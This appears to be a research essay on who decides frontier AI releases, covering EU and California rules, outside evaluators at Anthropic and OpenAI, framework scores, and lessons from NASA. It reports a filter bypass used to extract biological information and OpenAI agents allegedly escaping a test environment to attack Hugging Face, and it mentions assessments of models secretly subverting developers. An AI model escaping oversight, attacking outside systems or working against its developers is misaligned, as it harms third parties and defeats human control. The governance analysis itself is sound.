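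In another case, attackers use a leaked model from a different developer to get past a company's filters and extract dangerous biological information. The company considers keeping the service open for approved customers but concludes that attackers could break into those customers' accounts, so it withdraws the model from everyone.

Product owners are important in preparing for such cases because they know which customers can't safely lose the service. They can arrange an older model, other software or human operators as a replacement, and make sure that contracts allow the company to restrict access at short notice. However, the company shouldn't need product owners' consent for an urgent restriction, because they have the most to lose from it.

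O'Brien and colleagues leave open how to divide authority, so a company might base the division on how disruptive a restriction is and how easily someone can undo it. An engineer on duty could lower usage limits or tighten a filter for a day. The head of safety could restore an earlier version, and the chief executive would decide on a long withdrawal. Someone besides the person who wanted the model online should also have to approve bringing it back. One option in the paper is to forbid re-release until an independent review approves it.

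In April 2025, OpenAI took the quickest step first, editing the system prompt on Sunday night before beginning the full rollback on Monday. It could roll back because the previous version of GPT-4o still worked. If the only alternative had been to shut down a service with 500 million weekly users, an engineer on duty would have had much more reason to wait for someone senior.

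## What laws and outside assessors add to internal authority

Engineers, product owners, executives and directors all work for the company or its parent, but governments and independent researchers can also have some authority over a release. They may be able to see the evidence, publish what they find, certify that a model or its safeguards meet a standard, or stop the release. An outsider may have only some of these powers. For example, an independent researcher working in the company's offices might see almost every test result but be unable to delay a launch. A regulator that can take a model off the market might know only what the company reports.

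### The EU Code of Practice

The European Union's AI Act imposes extra duties on developers of the most advanced general-purpose models. The European Commission (2025) published a code of practice that sets out one way to fulfil them. Developers may demonstrate compliance in other ways, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Following the Code isn't conclusive evidence of compliance either, according to the objectives reproduced in Zacherl's *Code of Practice* (2025).

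The Code's safety and security chapter covers systemic risks, such as large-scale cyberattacks, biological weapons and models escaping human control. For each risk, the developer defines tiers of model capability, including at least one that its model hasn't reached, and explains why its criteria keep the risk acceptable. It then applies the criteria with a safety margin, in case its testers failed to draw out everything the model can do. If the risk isn't acceptable, the developer must add safeguards and repeat the assessment before continuing to develop, sell or use the model. It may also have to restrict or withdraw the model.

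The developer therefore writes the standard and judges whether the model meets it. The Code doesn't specify who in the company makes that judgment. A chief executive could make it after hearing advice, as at OpenAI, or share it with a safety officer, as at Anthropic in 2025. But the developer must send a report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, describing how it made the decision and whether outside evaluators influenced it. If OpenAI's chief executive rejected a recommendation from the Safety Advisory Group, an honest report would presumably mention it, so the AI Office could learn of an override that OpenAI hadn't made public.

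The Code is more specific about who manages the risk. Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces a model arrangement with four responsibilities:

| Responsibility | What it involves | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight | Supervising how the company assesses and reduces risk | A board committee, or an independent council or board |
| Ownership | Managing the risks and the response to serious incidents | Executives who run research or product, and managers under them |
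| Support and monitoring | Helping the owners and checking their work, including through risk assessments | An executive, such as a chief risk officer, who doesn't run research or product |
| Assurance | Telling the overseers whether all this is adequate | The head of internal audit or similar, with outside auditors as appropriate |

The Code presumes that a developer has defined responsibilities clearly if it adopts all four arrangements, but allows others. Whoever holds the responsibilities should get suitable staff, money, information and computing power.

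The arrangement is close to Fama and Jensen's separation of decision management from decision control. It makes the head of product responsible for a model's dangers, so someone who wants a launch can't treat them as another department's problem. The risk officer provides a check, but the Code doesn't give her a veto or a right to delay. If the invented developer adopted the arrangement and judged the risk from the attack code acceptable, the launch could go ahead over her objection, and she could only tell the board committee.

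The AI Office doesn't approve releases either. The developer has to give it the full report by the time the model goes on the market. If the AI Office thinks a developer is acting in good faith, the developer may deliver the full report up to 15 business days later, provided it immediately sends an interim version with its reasons for proceeding. The public could then be using a model for three weeks before the regulator saw the complete test results. The experts who led the chapter's drafting wanted the AI Office's safety unit to grow to 100 staff, and warned that its employees constantly faced urgent deadlines.

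The Code also requires the developer to give enough independent researchers free access after launch to the model's most capable version and to the version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model is similar to one already known to be safe. The developer selects the researchers but must publish its criteria. It may not retaliate against them for publishing what they find, as long as they follow certain rules. It can delay publication for at most 30 business days after learning of the findings, except in unusual cases, such as when disclosure would increase the risk.

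### State laws in the US

The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025), a law on frontier AI, took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025). Its main duties apply to developers that train a model using more than 10^26 computing operations and, with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Each must publish a framework describing how it handles catastrophic risks.

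Two of the required topics concern who decides. The developer must describe how it reviews risk assessments and safeguards "as part of the decision to deploy" a model or use it extensively inside the company, and which internal governance practices make sure staff follow the framework. SB 53 doesn't prescribe how to do either, so a company could probably comply by leaving the decision to its chief executive or by giving its safety team a veto. The framework must also cover how the developer uses third parties to assess risks and safeguards.

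However, developers have to comply with whatever they publish. A company that promised not to launch any model without the safety lead's consent would break the law by doing so, while one that promised only to consider the lead's advice could legally launch against it. Developers therefore have a reason to promise less than they actually do. According to the California Legislature's analysis of the bill, the fine for breaking a promise is capped at $1 million per violation, which is less than 0.2% of the annual revenue of any company subject to these duties.

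A large developer must also publish a summary of its risk assessments, and of the extent to which outside evaluators were involved, by the day it deploys a new or substantially modified model. Making the model available to even one outside customer counts as deployment, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. If the invented developer's model were large enough for the law to apply, its trial with forty customers would probably count. The developer would then have to publish a report when the trial began, but probably not a second one when the same model launched generally. The reporting duty would therefore not have prompted anyone to reconsider the risk when the tester got past the refusals.

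SB 53 requires large developers to send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, normally every three months. Developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. They may not punish a covered employee for telling the attorney general about a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe, so a tester can report such a danger to the state even after an executive has dismissed the warning.

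The RAISE Act, New York's law on frontier models, takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (Mondaq, 2026).

### How OpenAI complies on paper

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, its response to SB 53 and the EU Code, still relies on the *Preparedness Framework* for release decisions, so the chief executive or a delegate makes them. OpenAI OpCo LLC, one of its US companies, is responsible for complying with SB 53, and OpenAI Ireland Limited is responsible for complying with the Code. The Irish company's board oversees systemic risk "for EU purposes".

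OpenAI doesn't explain what the Irish directors could do if they objected to a release in Europe. It sends material changes to the framework to them and to the nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee for oversight. But a parent company can normally replace its subsidiary's directors, so they might find it hard to block a model that the chief executive had approved. The document also doesn't name the executive responsible for support and monitoring, who would be kept out of research and product under the Code's suggested arrangement. It is only a public summary, so the fuller version that OpenAI must give the AI Office may settle both points.

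Meeting the legal requirements may not make a model safe enough. *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), by METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, is a sample framework for a hypothetical developer that aims to meet or exceed both sets of rules. Under it, the company goes ahead with developing, selling or using a model only when it considers the risk acceptable. METR says it doesn't believe this framework would reduce risks to acceptable levels.

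### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies were Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. The accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Trump called it "morally binding", but it is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court.

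The accord's three elements resemble the ownership, assurance and oversight in the EU Code. The accord could matter most at companies whose boards had no safety committee. But a committee that only receives an auditor's report has much less power than OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, which can halt a release.

### METR's researchers inside Anthropic

On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to letting outside evaluators work inside it, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, both companies then sought considerable control over what the evaluators could publish because they feared leaks of trade secrets. Anthropic became more flexible during the talks and announced its terms on 15 October.

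Six METR employees have desks and computers at Anthropic and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams. Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues. The six can't see customer data, legally privileged documents or model architecture. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* explains that Anthropic withholds the architecture because the evaluators may also work with other companies, but says it will generally try to share architectural details when there is a strong enough reason. METR colleagues who work with Anthropic on other projects can't see the six evaluators' work.

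METR can publish its views on Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices, and Anthropic cannot veto them. Anthropic can insist on removing information in a few narrow categories, but METR may publicly dispute a removal without revealing the removed information. This arrangement is good for exposing bad decisions. If an executive overruled a safety team, METR could probably learn of it from the people involved and report it.

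Other evaluators have fewer rights than METR, which is in the highest of three tiers that Anthropic is setting up. Those in the middle tier receive less information but can also publish without approval. Those in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is starting in the lowest tier with a review of the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report.

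Anthropic compares its arrangement with METR to the supervision of large banks, where regulators station their own examiners. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs thinks the comparison counts against Anthropic, because large banks get whole teams of examiners and have decades of practice. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," he said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He expects the team to spend most of its time keeping up with documents. Bank examiners also work for the state, while Anthropic chose METR and could presumably end the arrangement. But METR takes no money from AI companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites*, so losing access would reduce its influence but not its income.

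### OpenAI's four assessors

On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations. thezvi, who quotes the terms at length, gives these as the main ones:

| Assessor | What it examines | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months; OpenAI may request redactions |
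| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | One training run at first; a wider study of monitoring depends on further agreement |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks; no publication of results about models used only inside OpenAI |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | OpenAI's own researchers are the main audience, though Goodfire will publish some findings |

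Apollo's terms are the most detailed. It will assess four claims, including that training didn't reward models for subverting their developers and that no model has tried to do so during internal use. It will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but may not ask for a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how removals affect what readers can conclude.

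A stricter rule covers what employees say. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a monitoring system was off for a week. Apollo can publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, for example from logs. If OpenAI declines to confirm a statement, Apollo can report the refusal and how it limits the conclusions. OpenAI also selects which employees Apollo may talk to. If anyone else approaches Apollo, it has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). An employee is unlikely to complain about an executive under these terms.

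Critics object that this falls far short of the "employee-like access" Altman promised in September. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, said that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages on Slack. Mikita Balesni, a former OpenAI researcher quoted by thezvi, recalled asking colleagues why auditors still had to negotiate for small improvements in access after Altman's public commitment, and said nobody had a good answer. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo for technical, security or intellectual property reasons. (The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI.)

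OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded assessments, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to more employees. ITPro reports that OpenAI linked the agreements to the White House accord, in which it had agreed to independent assessments of its safety controls. The announcement left out Altman's stronger promise, as thezvi notes.

Narrow assessments can still be useful, though the critics are right about the promise. Six people who spend four months on four claims may reach firmer conclusions than six people trying to follow everything at Anthropic. When two METR employees and another researcher investigated OpenAI after the attack on Hugging Face, they had six days on site and so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the three, wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident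 or missing key details.

For release decisions, the more serious gap is that, as thezvi points out, none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. A chief executive could reject a recommendation from the Safety Advisory Group, and no assessor would have a reason to look into it. Transluce may come closest to filling the gap, because it and OpenAI intend to run a second assessment, lasting about eight weeks in early 2027, that would cover how test results inform release decisions.

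### Who can certify or stop a release

None of these assessors issues a certificate that a model needs before release. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes third-party assessments as ways to confirm safety claims or provide more evidence for them. Executives can read this evidence and decide as they like. If the law or a company's rules required a certificate, the assessor could block a release by withholding it.

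Some groups are trying to define what such a certificate might mean. Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, leads AVERI, an auditing institute that launched in January 2026. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) reports that AVERI's founding paper defined four AI Assurance Levels and argued that credible audits need deep access. The levels could help directors distinguish an auditor who had read a company's documents from one who had tested its systems. Certification also needs tests that a developer can't prepare its model to pass. MINT Research cites three Google DeepMind staff who describe a method that keeps an evaluator's test prompts hidden from Google.

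A developer that picks and pays its own certifier might get a lenient one, as critics say happens in accounting. The EU Code guards against this by not counting evaluators as independent if they depend on the developer financially or operationally, or are under its management.

The European Commission has the strongest power to stop a model. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models by requesting information, demanding access to models and having them recalled. Article 93 also lets the Commission have a model's availability restricted or have the model withdrawn from the market.

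| Outsider | See | Publish | Certify | Stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Commission | Full reports, and models on request | Within confidentiality rules | No | Yes, in the EU market |
| California, under SB 53 | Public reports, incident reports, summaries of internal risk | Little of what developers submit in confidence | No | No, but it can seek fines |
| Independent evaluators under the EU Code | Released models, including versions with few safeguards | Yes, usually within 30 business days | No | No |
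| METR at Anthropic | Most internal systems | Yes, with narrow redactions | No | No |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | Material for one chapter of a risk report | With Anthropic's approval | No | No |
| OpenAI's four assessors | Selected models, data and staff | Some findings | No | No |

The European Commission can take a model off the European market, but this wouldn't stop the developer from selling it elsewhere, and it does little once the developer has published the model's weights. The Commission may also have no time to object before launch, because the AI Office might not receive the report with the developer's reasons for release until launch day. Requiring the report a few weeks earlier would give the Commission that time, but unless it had enough specialists to read the report before launch, the requirement would delay safe models without any benefit.

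An assessor who can publish may sometimes have more influence before a launch than a regulator who can act only afterwards. If METR told Anthropic's executives that it would soon publish an objection to a model, they would have to consider how customers, directors and the Commission would react. METR could do this only if it learned of the danger in time and was willing to risk losing its access.

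## What studies of developers have found

Most people who study developers have far less access than METR's team had at Anthropic. Some score companies' published rules, which shows what a company has promised but not whether it keeps its promises. Others interview staff, who can describe whose view prevails in practice, though only some are willing to talk.

### Scores for frontier safety frameworks

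The most detailed scoring is *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, which the nonprofit SaferAI published in December 2025 and later revised. It covers twelve companies that published frameworks after an international summit in Seoul in 2024, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. SaferAI scored each company on 65 criteria, which it adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A company gets 0% for a practice its framework doesn't mention, 25% for one it partly covers and 75% or more for a detailed commitment. Firm wording such as "we will" scores higher than "we may consider". The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analysing them, reducing them and governing the whole process. Within each group, SaferAI gave more weight to the criteria it thought more important.

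Overall scores range from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with OpenAI at 33% and a median of 18%. Scores for governance range from 7% to 49%, with a median of 20%. The governance criteria that bear most directly on release decisions gave these results:

| What SaferAI looked for | Highest score | Other scores |
|---|---|---|
| Rules for go/no-go decisions | 75% (Amazon, Anthropic, G42, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI) | Ten of the twelve reach at least 50%; Cohere and xAI get 10% |
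| Named owners of risks | 75% (Microsoft) | Anthropic and Nvidia get 50%; seven companies get 10% or less |
| An executive risk officer | 75% (Anthropic) | Eight companies get 0% |
| A management risk committee | 90% (G42) | Meta gets 25%; nearly all the others get 0% |
| A committee that advises management | 90% (OpenAI) | Meta and Naver get 25%; Anthropic gets 10% |
| A risk committee of the board | 90% (Naver, OpenAI) | Anthropic gets 25%; nine companies get 10% or less |
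| Internal audit | 50% (Microsoft) | Seven companies get 0% |

Companies explain how they will make go/no-go decisions much more clearly than they name who owns the risk or who can challenge a decision. SaferAI acknowledges that it scores whether a commitment is present, not whether it is good, so a high score for go/no-go rules means only that the rules are clear. OpenAI gets 75% under a framework that lets its chief executive reject the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation. A company whose chief executive decided everything alone could also score well by stating this clearly.

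The separate scores show more about how OpenAI divides authority. Its Safety Advisory Group scores 90% as an advisory committee but only 50% for challenging management, because leadership can decide without it. Anthropic scores 75% for an executive risk officer, but SaferAI couldn't tell whether the Responsible Scaling Officer makes decisions or checks those that others make. An officer who did both for the same release would weaken the separation that Fama and Jensen recommend.

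SaferAI gives G42, an Emirati technology company, 90% for a governance board made up of its general counsel and three managers responsible for AI or technology risk. SaferAI discloses that it helped G42 write its framework, so the score may partly reflect SaferAI's own advice. Companies outside the leading five developers have the top score on 16 of the 65 criteria. SaferAI suggests that the leaders could learn from them, but also that ambitious promises may be easier to make for companies that face less pressure to carry them out. For example, a company that never builds a dangerous model will never have to apply a rule that a committee must approve every such model.

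A company that copied the best provision on each governance criterion would score 75%, almost four times the median. SaferAI thinks the gap may be largest in governance because banks, airlines and nuclear operators have had risk committees and internal auditors for decades, so AI companies don't have to invent them. SaferAI doesn't know whether a practice that works at one AI company would work at another.

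### Why a low score may reflect silence

SaferAI gave Google DeepMind 12% for governance, well below the median. An earlier version of the company's framework named three councils. The version SaferAI scored no longer names them, and the company's score for advisory bodies fell. Google's other reports describe internal bodies that decide on releases, and the removal of the names is not evidence that Google abolished any council.

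SaferAI deliberately left such reports out, although its 2024 edition had counted all public documents. A technical report describes what a company did for one model, while a framework commits it to doing something every time. Large companies also publish more reports, so counting them would give those companies an advantage. The 12% is therefore a reasonable score for Google DeepMind's governance commitments, but a poor guide to how carefully it reviews models.

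Companies also have a reason to keep good practices out of their frameworks, because California can fine large developers for breaking a published promise. If a company keeps a good practice private, though, outsiders can't tell when the company drops it. SaferAI accepts that detailed commitments may create legal liability, but sees this as part of what makes a framework useful.

Scores can also be too high, because SaferAI takes commitments at face value. A company can raise its score by making promises that it later breaks. xAI, for example, committed in its framework to sharing evaluation results, then released Grok 4 without a model card, the document in which developers usually report them. Some scores are out of date, such as Anthropic's 34%, which is for the May 2025 version of a policy it replaced in February 2026.

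### What OpenAI's framework guarantees

In *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*, Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025) asked the narrower question of what this one OpenAI document obliges anyone to do. They used a method from design research that examines what an object makes easy, hard or impossible for different people. For example, a speed bump makes it hard to drive fast, and a locked gate makes it impossible to enter.

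Coggins and colleagues applied this method to OpenAI's leadership, its Safety Advisory Group and its board's Safety and Security Committee. For each relevant passage, they judged whether the framework demands, requests, encourages, allows, discourages or refuses something. Only "demand" and "refuse" describe rules that nobody can work around.

The researchers found no demands in the framework. In their reading, it requests tests for three kinds of danger, which fall within 3 of the 24 categories in a database of AI risks compiled at MIT. It allows the chief executive to reject the Safety Advisory Group's recommendations or decide without the group. The only passage they class as a refusal bars the group from filibustering, so on their analysis the document's firmest rule about authority protects the chief executive from the safety group.

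Some of Coggins and colleagues' reasoning is weak. They support the claim that the framework demands nothing partly by calling it "materially nothing more than a PDF file". By that standard, no company's published rules could demand anything, so the finding is not very informative about OpenAI in particular. They also classify the board's power to reverse a decision as a request, but it is a decision right that the chief executive can't set aside, even though nothing compels the board to use it.

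They question the independence of OpenAI's board committee because, they write, Altman helps lead it. They cite the committee's founding announcement, but Altman had since left the committee. The overlap between OpenAI's two boards is a better reason to doubt the committee's independence.

These objections don't undermine their main finding about release authority, that the chief executive may override the group. But the analysis can't show how often leadership does so, and a chief executive with this power could still follow every recommendation the group makes.

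### The AI Safety Index

The July 2026 edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* draws on a wider range of evidence. Seven experts graded nine companies using public documents, news reports and a 35-question survey that five of the companies answered. The institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from AI, stopped collecting evidence on 3 June, before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face.

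For governance and accountability, Anthropic received a B, OpenAI a C, Google DeepMind a C−, Meta a D+ and Alibaba Cloud a D−. DeepSeek, Mistral, xAI and Z.ai failed. Three of the four indicators behind these grades concern whistleblowing, and the fourth is whether a company's legal structure puts safety ahead of profit. A company could therefore get a good grade even if its chief executive could release any model without anyone else's approval.

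The experts discussed release authority under the heading of safety frameworks, where Anthropic received the highest grade, a B−. They criticised OpenAI for letting leadership override the Safety Advisory Group, and Meta for giving its board no specified power over deployment decisions. They found that xAI hadn't defined who decides. The Future of Life Institute adds that it is unclear which body inside Google DeepMind can halt a deployment independently of executives.

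Agreement between the index and SaferAI is weaker evidence than it might seem, because the institute's own experts graded safety frameworks using SaferAI's criteria and some of its underlying evidence. The experts also decided for themselves how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averages their grades and keeps the individual ones confidential, so a C could mean that all the experts thought a company was mediocre or that they disagreed sharply.

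The institute recommends that OpenAI remove leadership's power to override the Safety Advisory Group. The group's approval would then be required. Whether that would help depends on how often leadership overrides the group and how often the group is right. The index has no figures for either.

### Interviews with ethics staff

Interviews can uncover pressures that companies leave out of their frameworks. The main studies predate most companies' frameworks and cover staff who worked on ethics or "responsible AI", dealing with problems such as biased algorithms and misuse of personal data. They are best read as a history of people who tried to influence product launches without clear authority.

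For *Owning Ethics*, Metcalf, Moss and boyd (2019) interviewed 17 people at large technology companies with headquarters or sizeable offices in California. Fifteen were team leaders or senior staff with some responsibility for ethics, and two were outspoken employees who supervised nobody. The researchers also attended meetings of ethics staff and drew on their own earlier fieldwork in the industry.

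The interviewees relied mostly on persuasion. One described having to work through managers, review procedures and teams from several departments, and to negotiate for the power to approve a project. A senior research leader said that a review process had to add value for the people going through it, and that if it was only a "roadblock", they would ignore it "because they don't have to". Product teams therefore had something close to a veto over their reviewers. Engineers sometimes also judged whether a possible harm was technically realistic, which let them dismiss concerns about their own products.

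Ethics staff gained influence by connecting their concerns to what the company already wanted. Some argued that careful review produced a better product, while others pointed out that avoiding a scandal or a lawsuit saves money. Nearly all the staff said outside pressure was a main reason their jobs existed. Appeals to the company's interests work best for harms that would also hurt the company, so staff had a weaker case to make to executives about harms that would fall only on people outside it.

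Ethics staff also tried to change what their colleagues gained from a launch. Companies rewarded employees for revenue, new products and users' clicks, and at nearly every meeting the researchers attended, ethics staff discussed how to get some measure of ethics into annual performance reviews. There was no agreement on whom an ethics lead should report to. The options included the chief executive, the chief lawyer, the vice president for product, and technology executives such as the chief technical officer. A lead who reported to the vice president for product would hear about launches early but would depend on the person whose launches she might want to delay.

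Later studies found similar problems at other organisations. Rakova, Yang and colleagues interviewed 26 practitioners at 19 organisations on four continents for *Where Responsible AI Meets Reality* (2021). The practitioners most often complained of unclear accountability, rewards that discouraged their work and decision-makers who acted only under outside pressure. Some organisations had begun looking for problems before anyone complained, but this was not yet common.

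Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023) interviewed about 25 people for *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*. Ethics staff struggled to get attention in companies organised around product launches, and found it hard to express ethical concerns in the metrics their colleagues used to measure success. Frequent reorganisations broke up the relationships they relied on to learn about products and persuade people to change them. Raising a concern was also personally risky, especially for workers from marginalised groups.

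The finding about reorganisations is a good argument for a formal right to delay launches. Someone who can delay a launch only because she gets on well with the product manager loses that power when either of them changes teams. A written right stays with the job, although a reorganisation can still abolish the job or move it somewhere less useful. Google's plan to move some of its reviewers out of DeepMind could test this. The move should matter less if the reviewers have a fixed place in the approval process than if they rely on knowing the developers.

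Safety staff at frontier developers may have more power today than these ethics staff did. They run tests that their company has publicly promised, and they can point to a threshold instead of a general principle. The closest to a recent update on their position is the Future of Life Institute's survey, but companies answered it themselves, and it shows little about what happens when a tester disagrees with a product owner. Only Anthropic and OpenAI had published whistleblowing policies. The institute's experts thought that the records of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Alibaba didn't match their policies, and criticised Meta most for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement. Speaking up therefore still seems risky, even where a company has formal channels for it.

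People who agree to be interviewed about ethics at work probably care about it more than most of their colleagues, and may be more frustrated. The interviews leave out the product managers who ignored their advice, who might have described vague objections that arrived a week before launch. Metcalf and colleagues also note that companies rarely talk about products they decided not to launch, so outsiders hear less about reviews that succeeded than about those that failed.

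### NASA's independent technical authority

Metcalf and colleagues compare technology companies with NASA before the space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986. They cite the sociologist Diane Vaughan, who found that NASA's engineers and managers followed their procedures responsibly but gradually came to treat signs of danger as normal. After NASA lost a second shuttle, Columbia, in 2003, investigators directly addressed who should have authority over safety.

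During Columbia's launch, a piece of insulating foam broke off the fuel tank and damaged a wing. The shuttle broke up on its return to Earth, killing all seven astronauts. Foam had come off on earlier flights without causing a disaster, and managers had come to accept it. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board blamed NASA's organisation as well as the foam. The shuttle programme's managers were responsible for schedule and budget, but they also controlled the technical requirements and could waive them. The safety staff who were supposed to check their decisions depended on the programme for funding.

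The board recommended that an independent engineering authority control the technical requirements and all waivers to them. NASA headquarters would fund the authority directly, and the authority would have no responsibility for cost or schedule. It would also decide which events counted as anomalies and independently verify that a shuttle was ready to launch. Programme managers could still argue that a requirement was unnecessary, but they would have to convince the authority.

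In 2005 NASA gave this authority to its chief engineer, who delegated it to senior engineers in particular technical fields. NASA soon began to exercise it through the engineering departments of its field centres instead, but kept it separate from the programme's managers.

In June 2006, NASA's chief engineer and head of safety both recommended against launching the shuttle Discovery because foam might still break off from part of the tank. Michael Griffin, NASA's administrator, overruled them. Both officials accepted his decision, partly because the crew could shelter on the International Space Station if the shuttle was damaged. Discovery launched in July and returned safely.

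The two officials couldn't veto the launch, but they could object to it, and their budgets didn't depend on the programme. Griffin, the head of the agency, overruled them and took public responsibility for doing so. OpenAI's framework, by contrast, doesn't require the company to tell the public about an override. Discovery's safe return doesn't prove that Griffin was right, because a launch with a 1% chance of disaster will go well 99 times in 100.

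An AI developer would find it hard to copy the board's proposal today, because an authority that controls waivers needs firm requirements to waive. The Future of Life Institute's experts found that developers' thresholds are rarely quantitative. Metcalf and colleagues write that NASA had a clear idea of which losses were intolerable, such as a crew or a mission, while technology companies had set no such limits. Before copying the proposal, a developer would have to set the level each safeguard must reach.

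It is also hard to tell how much the new authority improved safety at NASA. The shuttle flew 22 more times after the Columbia accident without another loss. NASA had lost two shuttles in its first 113 flights, and at that rate the chance of 22 flights without a loss would be about two thirds. NASA had also redesigned parts of the tank and begun inspecting shuttles for damage in orbit, so any improvement can't be attributed to the new authority alone.

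Researchers face the same difficulty with AI developers, which release few major models and often change several rules at once after an incident. None of the studies described here compares outcomes under different divisions of authority. Researchers could learn more by studying events more common than disasters, such as objections from safety staff, delayed launches and executive overrides. Companies would need to record these events consistently and share the records, including those for models that were never released.

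## Where actual decisions departed from the written rules

Without such records, most of what outsiders know about objections inside AI developers comes from the few disputes that journalists, lawsuits and sometimes the companies have made public. A dispute can look like a broken promise even when the company's rules left the decision open. For example, OpenAI launched the flattering GPT-4o update in April 2025 despite testers' vague doubts, which its launch rules didn't treat as a reason to hold a model back.

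### Broken rules, permitted choices and missing rules

A company breaks a rule when someone doesn't do what the rule requires, but it uses discretion when the rule lets someone choose. Sometimes no rule covers the decision.

OpenAI's 2025 *Preparedness Framework* lets Altman reject the Safety Advisory Group's recommendations, so he would be using his discretion if he released a model after the group had recommended better safeguards. OpenAI would break the framework if it sold a new frontier model without testing it for dangerous capabilities. The framework wouldn't apply to a model whose only fault was that it flattered people.

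California can fine a large developer for breaking its published framework, but not for an override that the framework allows. Someone who objects to such an override has to get the framework changed, which at OpenAI also needs leadership's approval.

Some duties begin only when a company reaches a particular conclusion about its model. OpenAI's framework, for example, requires safeguards during development for models at its Critical level. If staff underestimate a model and rate it below that level, they may do what the framework was meant to prevent without clearly breaking it.

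A rule can also require tests without setting how long they must last. Suppose a fault appears in 3 of every 1,000 conversations with a model. Testers who run 1,000 conversations in two weeks have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. If managers allow only three days and the testers run 250 conversations, the chance falls to 53%. The company complies with the rule in both cases, so an approver needs to ask how much testing took place as well as what it found.

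### Reviews that may not have taken place

Microsoft reportedly tested a model without the approval of the Deployment Safety Board, which it shared with OpenAI. This would be a skipped review if the board's rules covered trials as well as full releases, but the test was allowed if they covered only full releases.

A September 2026 dispute concerned OpenAI's releases of Astra, the model it had placed at Critical for cybersecurity. A watchdog group called the Midas Project said that OpenAI had committed to publishing risk assessments, including for "loss of control" dangers, and had not done so (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*).

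If the Midas Project is right, OpenAI violated SB 53, which requires developers to publish a summary of these assessments by launch day.

A missing document doesn't prove that OpenAI skipped the assessment. Staff may have assessed the risk and given the results to the chief executive without publishing them, which would be a failure to inform the public. OpenAI might also argue that other documents it released with the model contained the required summary. If OpenAI did skip the assessment, the person who approved the launch didn't know what risk he was accepting.

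### California's suit over the Hugging Face attack

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group in San Francisco Superior Court over how OpenAI tested and trained its models. Although the suit does not concern a release, it is relevant here because Bonta claims that OpenAI broke its own safety policies, and because the people who decide whether to continue a dangerous test face many of the same pressures as those who decide whether to launch a model.

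The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* describes the attack on Hugging Face as lasting about two and a half days. About 700 agents allegedly took part, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. OpenAI has said it learned that it had lost control only after Hugging Face told it about the attack, days later. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports that one of the two models under test was never released. A review held only before public launches might therefore never have examined it.

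In its complaint, the state alleges that OpenAI failed to comply with its own internal policies, kept testing despite evidence that its safeguards couldn't contain the models, and "ignored or missed" signs that agents had escaped the test environment.

If nobody noticed that agents had escaped, OpenAI needed better monitoring, and a safety team veto would have made no difference. But if someone noticed and let the test continue, it matters who that person was and whether anyone could have overruled them. Not For Private Gain reports that responders noticed suspicious activity in June and saw no need to stop it, which sounds more like a misjudged warning than a missed one. After agents crashed a server in July, someone presumably also decided that a patch was enough for testing to resume.

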